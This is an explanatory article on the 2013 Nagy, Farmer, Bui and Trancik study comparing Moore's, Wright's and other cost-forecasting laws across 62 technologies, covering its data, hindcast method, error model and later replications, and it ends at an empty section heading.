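# Moore's law and Wright's law compared: the 2013 study by Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik

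## The six proposed laws and the data on 62 technologies

Many manufactured goods become cheaper over time and as their makers produce more of them. In an extreme case, the price of one watt of solar module capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, according to Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). Engineers and economists have proposed several simple rules to describe such declines. Moore's law, in its general form, relates a technology's cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to the total quantity ever produced. The choice of rule matters to anyone planning around future prices. For example, estimates of what it will cost to limit climate change depend heavily on how cheap the relevant technologies are expected to become.

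*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, published in PLoS ONE in February 2013, compared how well six rules predict future cost, using records for 62 technologies. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Quan M. Bui and Jessika E. Trancik wrote it. All four worked at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and Trancik also worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The gap was small because the production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially, which makes the two laws nearly equivalent.

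### The quantities in the laws

Nagy and colleagues measured progress only by unit cost, written y, which is the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit of a product. They concede that no single number can measure how good a technology is, since a computer has speed, storage and size as well as a price. They chose cost because it can be compared across products as different as beer and transistors.

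Annual production, q, is the number of units made in a year. Cumulative production, x, also called "experience" in the literature, is the total number of units made up to a given date. If a new industry makes 100 units in its first year, 150 in its second and 250 in its third, then in the third year q is 250 and x is 500.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, published a short article, *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*. Moore tracked the number of transistors on a microchip, which grew exponentially with time. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) credits the name "Moore's law" to the Caltech professor Carver Mead. In the familiar version of the law, the count doubles every two years.

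That original claim concerned one product, and the quantity it tracked was a count of components, not a unit cost. Later researchers looked at other technologies, many of them unrelated to computing, and proposed that exponential improvement was common, only slower. The 2013 paper tests this general version:

y = B·exp(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is a constant that sets the starting level, and m is a rate specific to the technology. With m = 0.10, each year multiplies the cost by exp(−0.10), or about 0.905, so the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves in just under 7 years. Farmer and Lafond estimate almost exactly this rate for solar modules. Transistors, at 0.50, halve in cost in about 17 months, while primary aluminium, at 0.02, takes about 35 years. In Nagy and colleagues' data, the cost of computing hardware falls unusually fast, but exponential decline is common. They therefore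 disagree with Bill Gates, who once called exponential improvement rare and said that information technology had spoiled people.

Time is the only variable in the formula for Moore's law, which leaves out research budgets, sales and factory output. Nagy and colleagues therefore take the law to mean that progress is "inexorable". Economists call this an exogenous time trend, meaning that cost falls over time regardless of how much anyone produces. A weaker reading is that time stands in for research and general scientific advance, in which case the law would hold only while those continued at their usual pace.

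### Wright's law

Wright's law is older. Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published *Factors affecting the cost of airplanes* in 1936. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright showed that the labour cost or total cost of a specific airplane design fell as a power of the number built. Wright's subject was better manufacture of a fixed design, and improvement through new designs lay outside it. The step to whole industries came later: Farmer (2008), in *Patterns of technological evolution*, attributes it to the Boston Consulting Group in 1968. The 2013 paper tests the broad version, in which one series can run through many generations of a product:

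y = B·x^(−w)

The exponent w determines how much the unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. With w = 0.32, a doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80. If a unit costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 of them, it costs $80 at 2,000 and $64 at 4,000. The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−w), is the learning rate, here 20%. Aircraft makers long treated a rate close to this as standard. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* refers to the "Minus One-third Curve", or the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". Both names fit because when w is one third, each doubling leaves about 79% of the cost.

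Learning rates vary widely between technologies. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated exponents for 51 technologies, most of them from the same database as the 2013 study. The exponent is 0.38 for solar modules (a learning rate of 23%), 0.85 for transistors (about 45%) and 0.07 for wind turbines (5%).

The usual explanation of Wright's law is learning by doing. Workers and engineers find better methods as they produce, and cumulative production is a proxy for their effort. Nagy and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes knowledge accumulates without loss, since the formula gives a unit made thirty years ago the same weight as one made last month. The formula also doesn't require learning to be the cause. Lafond and colleagues prefer the name "Wright's law" to "learning curve" for that reason, and they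 list economies of scale, input prices, and research and development among the other influences on cost.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag. It replaces x with x − q, cumulative production up to the end of the previous year, so this year's output isn't used to predict this year's cost.

### Goddard's law and the two combined laws

C. Goddard attacked the learning explanation in 1982, in a paper with the title *Debunking the learning curve*. On this account economies of scale do all the work: a large plant makes each unit more cheaply than a small one, however long either has been running. The formula uses annual production alone:

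y = B·q^(−s)

An industry that makes 1,000 units every year illustrates how Goddard's law differs from the other two. Under Moore's law, its unit cost falls by the same percentage each year. Under Wright's law, with w = 0.32, the cost falls by 20% between the end of the first year and the end of the second, but the next 20% takes two years and the one after that takes four, because each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the last. Under Goddard's law, the cost stays constant, and it would rise if annual production fell.

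Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large producer of specialty chemicals and published the results in 2000 as *What's experience got to do with it?* The law that carries their names in the 2013 comparison joins Goddard's variable to Wright's:

y = B·q^(−s)·(x − q)^(−w)

The law proposed by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen allows scale and accumulated experience to lower costs separately. As Lafond and colleagues summarise their explanation, past production leads a firm to expect more production in future, which makes research into cheaper processes worth paying for. Experience would then predict cost quite well even if nobody learned anything on the factory floor.

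The economist William Nordhaus supplied the remaining law in a 2009 working paper, *The perils of the learning model for modeling endogenous technological change*. It puts the calendar and cumulative production side by side:

y = B·exp(−mt)·x^(−w)

The formula reduces to Moore's law when w is zero and to Wright's law when m is zero. In principle, fitting it to data would show how much of a cost decline each law accounts for. The "perils" in the title refer to the difficulty of separating the two effects in practice, which Nagy and colleagues also encountered.

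Nagy and colleagues fitted the laws by taking logarithms, which turns every formula into a linear equation. In the table below, a, b and c are the constants to estimate, and each equation also has a noise term.

| Law | Equation fitted | What a forecaster has to know about the future year |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = a·t + b | The date |
| Wright | log y = a·log x + b | Cumulative production |
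| Wright, lagged | log y = a·log(x − q) + b | Cumulative production to the end of the year before |
| Goddard | log y = a·log q + b | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log y = a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b | Annual production, and cumulative production to the end of the year before |
| Nordhaus | log y = a·t + c·log x + b | The date and cumulative production |

The last column matters in practice because a forecaster can use Moore's law knowing only the date, but must first predict or assume production to use any of the other laws.

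### The Performance Curve Database

The data came from the Performance Curve Database, an online collection that Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. In an abstract for the Oxford Martin School, Nagy describes the purpose as finding regularities across industries that could support the forecasts that corporate strategies, industry roadmaps and government policies depend on.

The 62 series fall into four categories: chemical, hardware, energy and other. Each gives one value a year, over spans of 10 to 39 years. The longest include transistors, DRAM (the standard type of computer memory chip), primary aluminium and primary magnesium. Nagy and colleagues took the figures from research articles, government reports, market research and other published sources, and they accepted a series if it met these conditions:

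- the product kept the same functional unit throughout the period;
- the series had both a price or cost per unit and a production figure;
- it covered at least 10 years, with no year missing.

Beyond that, the researchers used all the data available, because most of the series are too short to distinguish between the laws on their own.

Much of the data is still public. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) has 66 downloadable series, with dates between 1929 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond used these series, which come mostly from the Performance Curve Database and overlap heavily with the 62 but are not the same set. The download contains costs but not production figures, so it can be used to retest Moore's law but not Wright's.

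### Weaknesses of the data

Researchers often use prices in place of costs because firms rarely publish what a unit costs them to make. Lafond and colleagues warn that this introduces a bias whenever prices and costs change at different rates. For example, if a firm sells at a loss to win an early lead and raises its margins later, its price will fall more slowly than its cost.

Units also change, despite the rule about functional units. A transistor inside a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate component of the 1950s. Farmer and Lafond give television sets as a bad case, since their quality rose dramatically while the unit remained "one television". Even a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which is a very stable unit, has become cleaner and safer to generate, and its price includes the expense of those improvements. They considered correcting for quality but found it would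 take too much work, and dropping every doubtful series would have left them with very little data.

Cumulative production is hard to measure because records seldom go back to the first unit. Lafond and colleagues assumed that production had always grown at the average rate seen in the data. If an industry made 100 units in its first recorded year and grew by 10% a year, this method adds 1,000 earlier units; at 1% growth, it adds 10,000. So the guess is largest for slow-growing products, and it raises their estimated exponents. Milk's exponent of 2.6 is therefore unreliable as evidence about dairy farming.

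Chemicals also make up 43 of the 66 series in Farmer and Lafond's closely related set, which counts metals such as aluminium and magnesium as chemicals. Many of these series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, and end by then. They therefore cover much the same decades of post-war growth and miss the oil shock of 1973, which mattered a good deal to products made from oil. Nagy and colleagues also remark that annual production rarely fell much in their data, and that more cases of falling production would have tested Goddard's law better.

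The data's most serious weakness is selection bias. Lafond and colleagues state that the database grew out of published experience curves and is not a representative sample of technologies, which limits how far the results apply to others. Researchers had less reason to draw a curve for a product whose cost fluctuated erratically or never fell. The bias is not total, since refined cane sugar is among the 62 and Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant improvement in the cane sugar series they examined.

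Nagy and colleagues accept that the data series almost certainly contain significant errors, which they expect to make forecasts look worse. But they argue that with many independent series, the biases in the database as a whole should be random rather than systematic, and that pooling the series should reduce the effect of those biases.

Using many series helps with errors that differ from one series to the next, such as an overstated price or a badly estimated output, but it does little about selection. If every series had to pass the same filter, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate for the technologies that pass and no information about the rest. The 62 series are also not fully independent. They include both "Aluminum" and "PrimaryAluminum", and Farmer and Lafond later removed near-duplicates when they worked from the same database. Farmer and Lafond also reran their analysis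 with various series left out and got much the same results, which is some reassurance that no single group of products drives the findings, though this check cannot cover technologies that nobody recorded.

Selection probably distorts the size of the forecast errors more than the ranking of the laws. If the smooth declines were the ones published, the errors measured on these 62 series will be too small for a technology picked at random, but all the laws were tested on the same series. The ranking may also be biased, because people who collect both cost and production figures usually do so to draw an experience curve. If tidy curves were published more often than untidy ones, the sample is somewhat biased towards Wright's law.

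## How the laws were tested and how they ranked

Nagy and colleagues tested the six laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law to a technology's record up to some past year, used the fit to forecast costs in later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the complete record, since a formula with enough adjustable constants can match past data closely and still forecast badly.

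### The hindcast step by step

For one law and one technology, the procedure is:

1. Choose a past year as the origin of the forecast.
2. Fit the law to the data from before the origin by ordinary least squares, which picks the constants that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data.
3. Use the fitted line to forecast the cost in every later year of the record.
4. Subtract the logarithm of each forecast from the logarithm of the actual cost. The difference is the logarithmic error.
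5. Move the origin to another year and repeat.

Suppose a record runs from 1960 to 1980 and the origin is 1970. The line fitted to the 1960s gives a cost of $40 for 1975, but the actual cost is $50. The forecasting horizon is five years, and the error is log 50 − log 40, or 0.097 in base-10 logarithms. A chemical with a forecast of 4 cents and an actual cost of 5 cents has the same error, so errors for cheap and expensive products can be compared directly. Forecasts of twice the true cost and half the true cost also have errors of the same size.

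This procedure gives many measurements of forecast error from fairly little data. The final comparison used 37,745 errors, about 7,500 for each of five laws, and most came from long records. For example, if a fit needs at least five years of data, a 10-year record yields 15 forecasts per law and a 39-year record yields 595. Results for horizons of 20 years or more depend entirely on the longer series, such as transistors and primary aluminium.

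### The error model

A simple average of each law's errors would have been hard to interpret, because errors grow with the forecast horizon and a product with an erratic price produces large errors under every law. The errors are also correlated. Forecasts of a product's 1980 cost made in 1970 and 1971 use nearly the same data, so if one is too low, the other probably is too. The 37,745 errors therefore contain much less information than the same number of independent errors would, and a test that ignored the correlation could make trivial differences between laws look significant.

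Nagy and colleagues pooled all the errors in one statistical model to deal with these problems. It describes the root error, which is the square root of the absolute logarithmic error. An error of 0.097, for instance, has a root of 0.31. They chose the square root after trying a whole family of power transformations, because it gave the best statistical fit when they modelled errors as a straight line in the horizon:

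expected root error = (a_law + a_dataset) + (b_law + b_dataset) × horizon

Each law has its own intercept a_law and slope b_law, which are the same for every dataset, and comparing these values across laws ranks the laws. The terms a_dataset and b_dataset are the same for every law and adjust the line for products that are easier or harder to predict than average.

Fitting a separate line for each of 62 datasets under each of five laws would have taken 62 × 5 × 2 = 620 parameters, while the pooled model has 16. Ten are the intercepts and slopes of the five laws. Three more are the two variances and the covariance of a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on zero, from which Nagy and colleagues assumed each dataset's adjustments to the intercept and slope were randomly drawn. The last three describe the scatter around the line. One sets its size, which increases with the expected error.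 The other two set how strongly the errors of one law on one dataset are correlated, and how quickly that correlation fades as the origins and target years move apart.

The saving depends on what Nagy and colleagues call their key postulate, that the same kind of process generates the costs of all technologies and only its parameters differ. As a partial check, they note that if the normal distribution is right, about 3 of the 62 datasets should fall outside the region meant to contain 95% of them, and one does.

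### What "2.5% per year" means

The fitted intercepts lie between 0.16 and 0.19 and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper's abstract gives the typical slope as "2.5% per year", which means that the root error grows by about 0.025 a year, not that a forecast goes wrong by another 2.5% each year. Converting the root error to an ordinary error requires squaring it and then undoing the logarithm. The logarithms are base 10, as shown by a caption in the paper that describes an error of 10^0.5 as a forecast about three times the actual value.

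With an intercept of 0.175 and a slope of 0.025, near the middle of the ranges, the results are:

| Horizon | Root error | Logarithmic error | Typical error as a factor | Range around a forecast of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.200 | 0.040 | 1.1 | $91 to $110 |
| 5 years | 0.300 | 0.090 | 1.2 | $81 to $123 |
| 10 years | 0.425 | 0.181 | 1.5 | $66 to $152 |
| 20 years | 0.675 | 0.456 | 2.9 | $35 to $286 |

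The percentage error accelerates because the logarithmic error grows with the square of the root error. The factor grows by about 2% in the first year and about 8% in the twentieth. "Typical" here means roughly the median, because the model assumes that root errors scatter symmetrically around the line. About half of all forecasts should therefore miss by more than the factor in the table.

Taking the absolute value also removes the sign of each error, so the model can show how far forecasts miss but not whether they tend to be too high or too low.

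### The ranking

Nordhaus's law, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large and inconsistent errors. Nagy and colleagues attributed them to overfitting, and because of these errors they dropped the law before fitting the error model.

Suppose, for example, that production has grown by about 10% a year while cost has fallen by about 3% a year. A fit could attribute the whole decline to time, the whole decline to production, or a 10% annual rise to time and a 13% annual fall to production. All three match the past equally well, so small chance variations in the data determine which one least squares produces. If production growth then slows to 5%, the first predicts that cost will keep falling by 3% a year, the second that it will fall by 1.5%, and the third that it will rise by 3.5%.

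The remaining five laws performed similarly:

- **Goddard's law**, which uses annual production alone, was worse at short horizons. Its intercept was significantly higher than that of any other law at the 5% level.
- **The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen** was worse at long horizons. Its slope was significantly steeper than those of Wright's law, lagged Wright's law and Goddard's law. Nagy and colleagues blame its extra parameter, which makes overfitting more likely.
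- **Moore's law** was also somewhat worse at long horizons, but less clearly. Its slope was at the boundary of rejection in favour of Wright's.
- **Wright's law** had neither weakness, with or without the one-year lag.

Nagy and colleagues infer from Goddard's result that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks, which suggests that learning matters as well as economies of scale. They add that Goddard's law was not much worse than the others, so scale probably also matters a good deal. The first inference is uncertain because annual production fluctuates with recessions and strikes, while cumulative production is smooth, and a noisy predictor would raise errors at short horizons even if learning had no effect.

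The statistical evidence for ranking Wright's law above Moore's is weak. Five laws make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on both intercept and slope makes 20 tests. If the laws were equally good, an average of one test would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The error model also gives each dataset the same adjustment under every law. If Wright's law suits some products and Moore's law suits others, the effective sample for comparing them is closer to 62 products than to thousands of errors, and the model understates the uncertainty. On the other hand, the model treats the leftover errors of different laws as independent, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Lafond and colleagues later found that errors from Moore's and Wright's laws usually have the same sign and a similar size. They also saw a slight advantage for Wright's law at the longest horizons,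 but put little weight on it because few forecasts reach that far.

Trancik told MIT News in 2013 that "some of the proposals do markedly better than others". That is true of the gap between Nordhaus's law and the other five, but the paper describes the differences among those five as "not dramatic". Erin Baker, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that the near-tie between Wright's and Moore's laws was "surprising and useful".

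Forecast error depended far more on the technology than on the law. The adjustments to the intercept ranged from about −0.10 to 0.17 across datasets, while the laws' intercepts differed by at most 0.03. The adjustments to the slope ranged from −0.018 to 0.015, while the laws' slopes differed by 0.004. Both ranges are roughly ten times as wide across datasets as across laws. With the intercept held at 0.175, a 20-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.7 for a product with a slope of 0.015 and by a factor of 5.8 for one with a slope of 0.035. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest products to forecast.

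### Wright's forecasts depend on knowing future production

In the hindcast, forecasts from Moore's law used only the date, while those from Wright's law used the actual cumulative production in each target year, which nobody knew at the time of the forecast. Forecasts from Wright's law are therefore conditional on production, giving the cost of a product once the industry has made a certain amount of it.

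In a real forecast, a wrong guess about production adds to the error. If a product has a learning rate of 20% and a forecaster expects twice as much cumulative production as the industry achieves, the forecast cost is 20% too low for that reason alone, a logarithmic error of about 0.10. The typical error at ten years, from all causes, is 0.18.

Whether the comparison was fair depends on how the forecasts are used. A government deciding how many wind turbines to subsidise partly controls production and wants to know what cost would follow from each choice, so a conditional forecast suits it. An investor who can't influence the industry needs an unconditional forecast, and Nagy and colleagues did not compare the two laws on that basis. Wright's law ranked only narrowly ahead even when supplied with actual production, so their result gives such an investor little reason to prefer it to Moore's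 law.

### Trend lines that miss the latest price

A least-squares line follows the average trend of the whole record, so it need not pass through the most recent data point. Suppose a product costs $100 today, but its fitted trend, which falls by 5% a year, gives $80. The forecast for next year is then $76, which is 24% below today's cost. Such gaps between the trend and the latest data help explain why all the laws had sizeable errors even at the shortest horizons.

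Nagy and colleagues considered shifting each line to start from the latest observed cost. For Moore's law, this produces a random walk with drift, in which next year's cost equals this year's cost, less an average decline, plus a random shock. They kept the unshifted trend lines because earlier researchers had presented the laws that way and the errors were more stable. Since they treated every law the same way, their choice probably affected the size of short-range errors more than the ranking. Farmer and Lafond later adopted the random walk for Moore's law.

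### The forecast for solar electricity

Nagy and colleagues illustrated the method by forecasting the cost of electricity from residential solar panels. They applied Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009 and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These figures exclude storage. For comparison, they put coal-fired electricity at about 5 cents, measured at the power plant, and did not expect it to get cheaper.

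The forecast dropped sharply in its first year because solar costs had recently risen above the long-run trend. Nagy and colleagues attributed the rise to material costs and other effects, and reported that industry experts expected it to be brief.

The ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits, so an outcome outside them would be unremarkable. The range for solar in 2020, after 11 years, extends a factor of 2 either way, wider than the factor of about 1.6 for a typical technology. By 2030 the factor for solar is about 5, and the upper end of the range is more than 25 times the lower end.

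There is no known comparison of the 2020 forecast with the actual residential cost on the same basis. It would need a figure for household systems without storage, in the same inflation-adjusted dollars. Those are probably 2005 dollars, the unit used in Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2026), which credits its data to Gregory Nemet and to the 2013 study. The price of power from large solar farms is not a fair substitute, because Nagy and colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar electricity at about two thirds of the residential cost. Their forecast therefore corresponds to roughly 4 cents for a large plant in 2020, with a range of 2 to 8.

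### Models compared with experts

The hindcast compared the laws only with each other, but policymakers can often ask experts instead. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts from various past years with observed costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys of specialists. The others came from four models that used either time or cumulative installed capacity to predict cost.

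*How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, lists the six technologies compared as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell. The models did better overall. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and their median forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts' main fault seems to have been overconfidence. In a separate set of 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

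This supports using simple laws in practice, but the sample was small and the longest horizon was ten years. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, a climate research institute involved in the study, reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. All six technologies are also in the energy sector, so the same policies and market conditions could affect several of them at once.

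For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both models and experts were higher than the costs observed in 2019. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. The 2013 error model could not have revealed this shared bias because it discards the sign of every error.

Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law helps much with a technology that has almost no history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method for such cases that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then assign a learning rate based on older technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method against past costs of concentrated solar power,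 onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

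## Why the two laws give nearly the same forecasts

In *A theory of progress functions* (1979), D. Sahal explained mathematically why Moore's law and Wright's law give nearly the same forecasts. If cumulative production grows exponentially with time, then a cost that falls exponentially with time (Moore's law) also falls as a power of cumulative production (Wright's law), and vice versa.

### Sahal's identity

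The derivation starts from Moore's law and a second equation in which cumulative production grows at a constant rate g:

y = B·exp(−mt)

x = A·exp(gt)

The constant A sets the starting level of production. Solving the second equation for time gives

t = (1/g)·log(x/A)

and putting this into Moore's law gives

y = B·exp(−(m/g)·log(x/A)) = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

Since A and B are both constants, they combine into one, C = B·A^(m/g), which leaves

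y = C·x^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. If cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.30, then w is one third and the learning rate is about 21%. Moore's law gives the same answer, because production takes 2.3 years to double at that growth rate, and cost falls by about 21% in that time.

Conversely, if production grows exponentially and Wright's law holds, then Moore's law follows with m = w·g. The identity therefore gives no reason to treat either law as more basic.

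The algebra applies only where production grows exponentially, which neither law requires. If annual production grows at a steady rate, the algebra holds in the long run, because the growth rate of cumulative production approaches that same rate. Early on, the two rates can differ widely. If an industry makes 100 units in its first year and 110 in its second, annual production has grown by 10% and cumulative production by 110%. If output keeps growing by 10% a year, cumulative production still grows by almost 12% in the twenty-first year.

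### How well production fits an exponential

Nagy and colleagues checked the premise on their 62 technologies. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, a regularity they believed nobody had reported before. The fits ranged "from very good to rather poor", which they attributed partly to short and noisy records. They then estimated w, m and g separately for each technology and plotted w against m/g. The points clustered tightly along the line where the two are equal, and they concluded that Sahal was right.

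If a product's cumulative production grew exactly exponentially, least squares would give w = m/g even if its cost had swung up and down for decades. A tight cluster in the plot therefore confirms that production grew steadily, but not that either law describes cost well.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the check on 51 technologies and published the estimates for each one. Some examples:

| Product | Cost decline, m | Growth of cumulative production, g | m/g | Measured w |
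|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.214 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For solar modules the match is almost exact. It is less close for wind turbines and polystyrene, whose cumulative production grew much less evenly. The method of Lafond and colleagues gives the most weight to years in which cumulative production grew fastest, so if cost fell no faster than usual in those years, the measured w comes out below m/g. For wind turbines, w would be about 0.056 if unusually fast growth had no connection with cost in the same year, and about 0.106 if Wright's law held in full. The measured value is 0.071, with a standard error of about 0.024, so 19 years of data are too few to rule out either possibility.

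Some of the agreement also comes from how Lafond and colleagues estimated missing early production, because their method starts every product on an exponential path. For slow-growing products, the estimated early production is so large that later ups and downs in output barely affect the cumulative total. For milk, the year-to-year variation in the growth of cumulative production rounds to zero.

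### Why uneven production makes little difference

Swings in annual production usually do little to make the two laws' forecasts differ, because Wright's law uses cumulative production. Suppose an industry has made 1,000 units and normally makes another 100 this year, but a strike halves this year's output. Annual production is then 50% below normal, while cumulative production is 1,050 instead of 1,100, or 4.5% below.

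Lafond and colleagues worked out how much smoothing to expect. They modelled annual production as a random walk with an upward drift of g a year. For small, independent shocks and a long history, they found that

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in annual production × tanh(g/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 when g is small. At a growth rate of 0.10, the variance of cumulative production is about 5% of the variance of annual production. Volatility is the square root of the variance, so the volatility of cumulative production is about 22% of that of annual production.

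Primary aluminium is a good test because its output was erratic. Annual production grew at an average rate of 0.088, with a volatility of 0.256. The formula predicts a volatility of about 0.054 for the growth of cumulative production, and the measured figure is 0.040. Cumulative production therefore grew fairly smoothly despite large swings in annual output.

The formula is less accurate for some fast-growing products. It predicts 0.08 for solar modules and 0.23 for wind turbines, against measured values of 0.13 and 0.34. One likely reason is that growth rates persist, as Lafond and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper. A five-year boom moves the running total much more than five good years scattered among bad ones. The formula is also inaccurate for large shocks. Zadourian and Klümper (2017), in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*, derived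 the same formula in a different way and found that it matched accurate numerical results for small shocks. As the shocks grew, the true volatility first rose above the formula's value and then, for very large shocks, fell below it.

### The two laws as random walks

Instead of the trend lines of the 2013 study, Farmer and Lafond used the random-walk form of Moore's law:

log y (next year) = log y (this year) − m + shock

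Shocks accumulate instead of fading away. If K is the standard deviation of the annual shocks, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

K²·(τ + τ²/n)

where n is the number of annual changes used to estimate m. The first term comes from future shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The second comes from the estimate of m itself. An average of n changes has a variance of K²/n, and a mistake in the annual rate is multiplied by τ over τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ².

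For solar modules, K is about 0.15. These figures use natural logarithms, whereas the 2013 study gives errors in base 10. A ten-year forecast based on 33 annual changes has a standard error of 0.54, or a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. With only five annual changes, the factor is 2.3.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, fitting each forecast to five annual changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because a year of unusually fast cost decline tended to be followed by another. Adjusting the formula for this correlation made it match the errors, and it raises the ten-year factor for solar modules from 1.7 to about 2.1.

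The sizes match partly because Farmer and Lafond set the strength of the correlation at 0.63 to reproduce the errors. Averaging the estimates for individual products gave only 0.25. However, the single value fit all 20 forecast horizons, which is harder to achieve by tuning. Farmer and Lafond also kept only products whose cost had fallen significantly over the full record, including the years they then forecast. This selection favours any rule that predicts further decline.

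Lafond and colleagues then restated Wright's law in the same form:

change in log y = −w × (change in log x) + shock

They dropped two of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing because it lacked production figures and electric ranges because their output hadn't grown. Both studies belong to a line of work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking that Lafond reviews in *Forecasting technological progress* (2025).

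One reason for using annual changes is that any two series with strong trends look closely related when plotted against each other, even if they are unrelated. The conventional fit of Wright's law showed a standard warning sign of this problem in about half of the products. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that annual changes do little to fix the problem here. Their equation has no separate term for time, so it attributes a steady decline in cost entirely to production.

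### The comparison repeated

The restatement makes it possible to calculate how much better Wright's law should forecast if it is true. When cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the error formula for Wright's law is identical to the one for Moore's law. When growth has been uneven, the formula's second term is smaller, because the slope is easier to estimate when growth varies. For primary aluminium, if the forecast is based on five annual changes and average growth stays the same, the typical ten-year error would be only about 5% smaller than under Moore's law. Even for wind turbines, whose growth was very uneven, it would be about 17% smaller. Differences of this size are hard to detect in short, noisy records.

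Lafond and colleagues fitted both laws to windows of five annual changes and gave Wright's law the true future production. They divided the errors by the same K so that volatile and steady products could be compared. The errors of the two laws were highly correlated, and Wright's law did only slightly better. The noise left after fitting was also similar. For solar modules, it was 0.145 under Wright's law and 0.153 under Moore's. For wind turbines, it was 0.050 under Wright's law and 0.047 under Moore's, so Moore's law fits slightly better there.

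This result strengthens the 2013 finding, because the two laws' forecasts were still almost equally accurate under a different statistical model. It is only a partly independent replication, since most of the data came from the same database and Farmer worked on both studies.

Lafond and colleagues also forecast the price of solar modules up to 2025 under each law. They assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate of 0.318, or about 37% a year, which was faster than most experts expected. The annual price decline was then 0.1209 under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's law, so the two forecasts were almost identical. If the growth rate had halved, the forecast price after ten years would have been about 55% of its starting level under Wright's law, but still 30% under Moore's law.

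### Alberth's contrary result

By contrast, Stephan Alberth, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, published a test in 2008 that, according to Lafond and colleagues, found experience curves "vastly superior" to an exogenous time trend. The working-paper version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), describes the data and the test of Wright's law but does not include the time trend.

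Alberth used 12 technologies, including solar modules, gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol, DRAM and the Ford Model T. Starting with the first two data points, Alberth fitted a line to the logarithms of price and cumulative output, forecast the price, then added one more point and repeated. The logarithmic errors centred close to zero, even six doublings of cumulative output ahead. In dollars, the forecasts were too low on average, because the error is larger when the actual price is twice the forecast than when it is half the forecast.

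Several differences from the later work could explain the gap:

- Alberth chose products that were still growing, nearly all with at least three doublings of output to forecast. The later studies had four times as many products, including slow-growing chemicals and foods.
- Alberth measured the horizon in doublings of cumulative output, and Lafond and colleagues in years. A doubling took little more than a year for DRAM and between four and five years for ethanol.
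- Alberth fitted price levels to all the data up to the forecast date. Lafond and colleagues fitted annual changes over short windows.
- Alberth generally used the source data as they came, while Lafond and colleagues added an estimate of earlier production.

The treatment of early production may matter most. Without an allowance for earlier units, cumulative production grows very fast at first and then slows, as in the example of the industry that makes 100 units and then 110. If cost follows production, a time trend fitted to those first years will predict too steep a fall, and Wright's law will forecast much better. The correction used by Lafond and colleagues removes most of that early curve, which makes the laws much harder to tell apart. This explanation is a conjecture, and Alberth's contrary result rests on a small sample, with at most 130 forecasts one doubling ahead and only four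 products with enough data for six doublings. The larger studies are better evidence for technologies in general, but Alberth's result is a reason to doubt that the two laws forecast almost equally well in very young industries.

### Equal accuracy and causes

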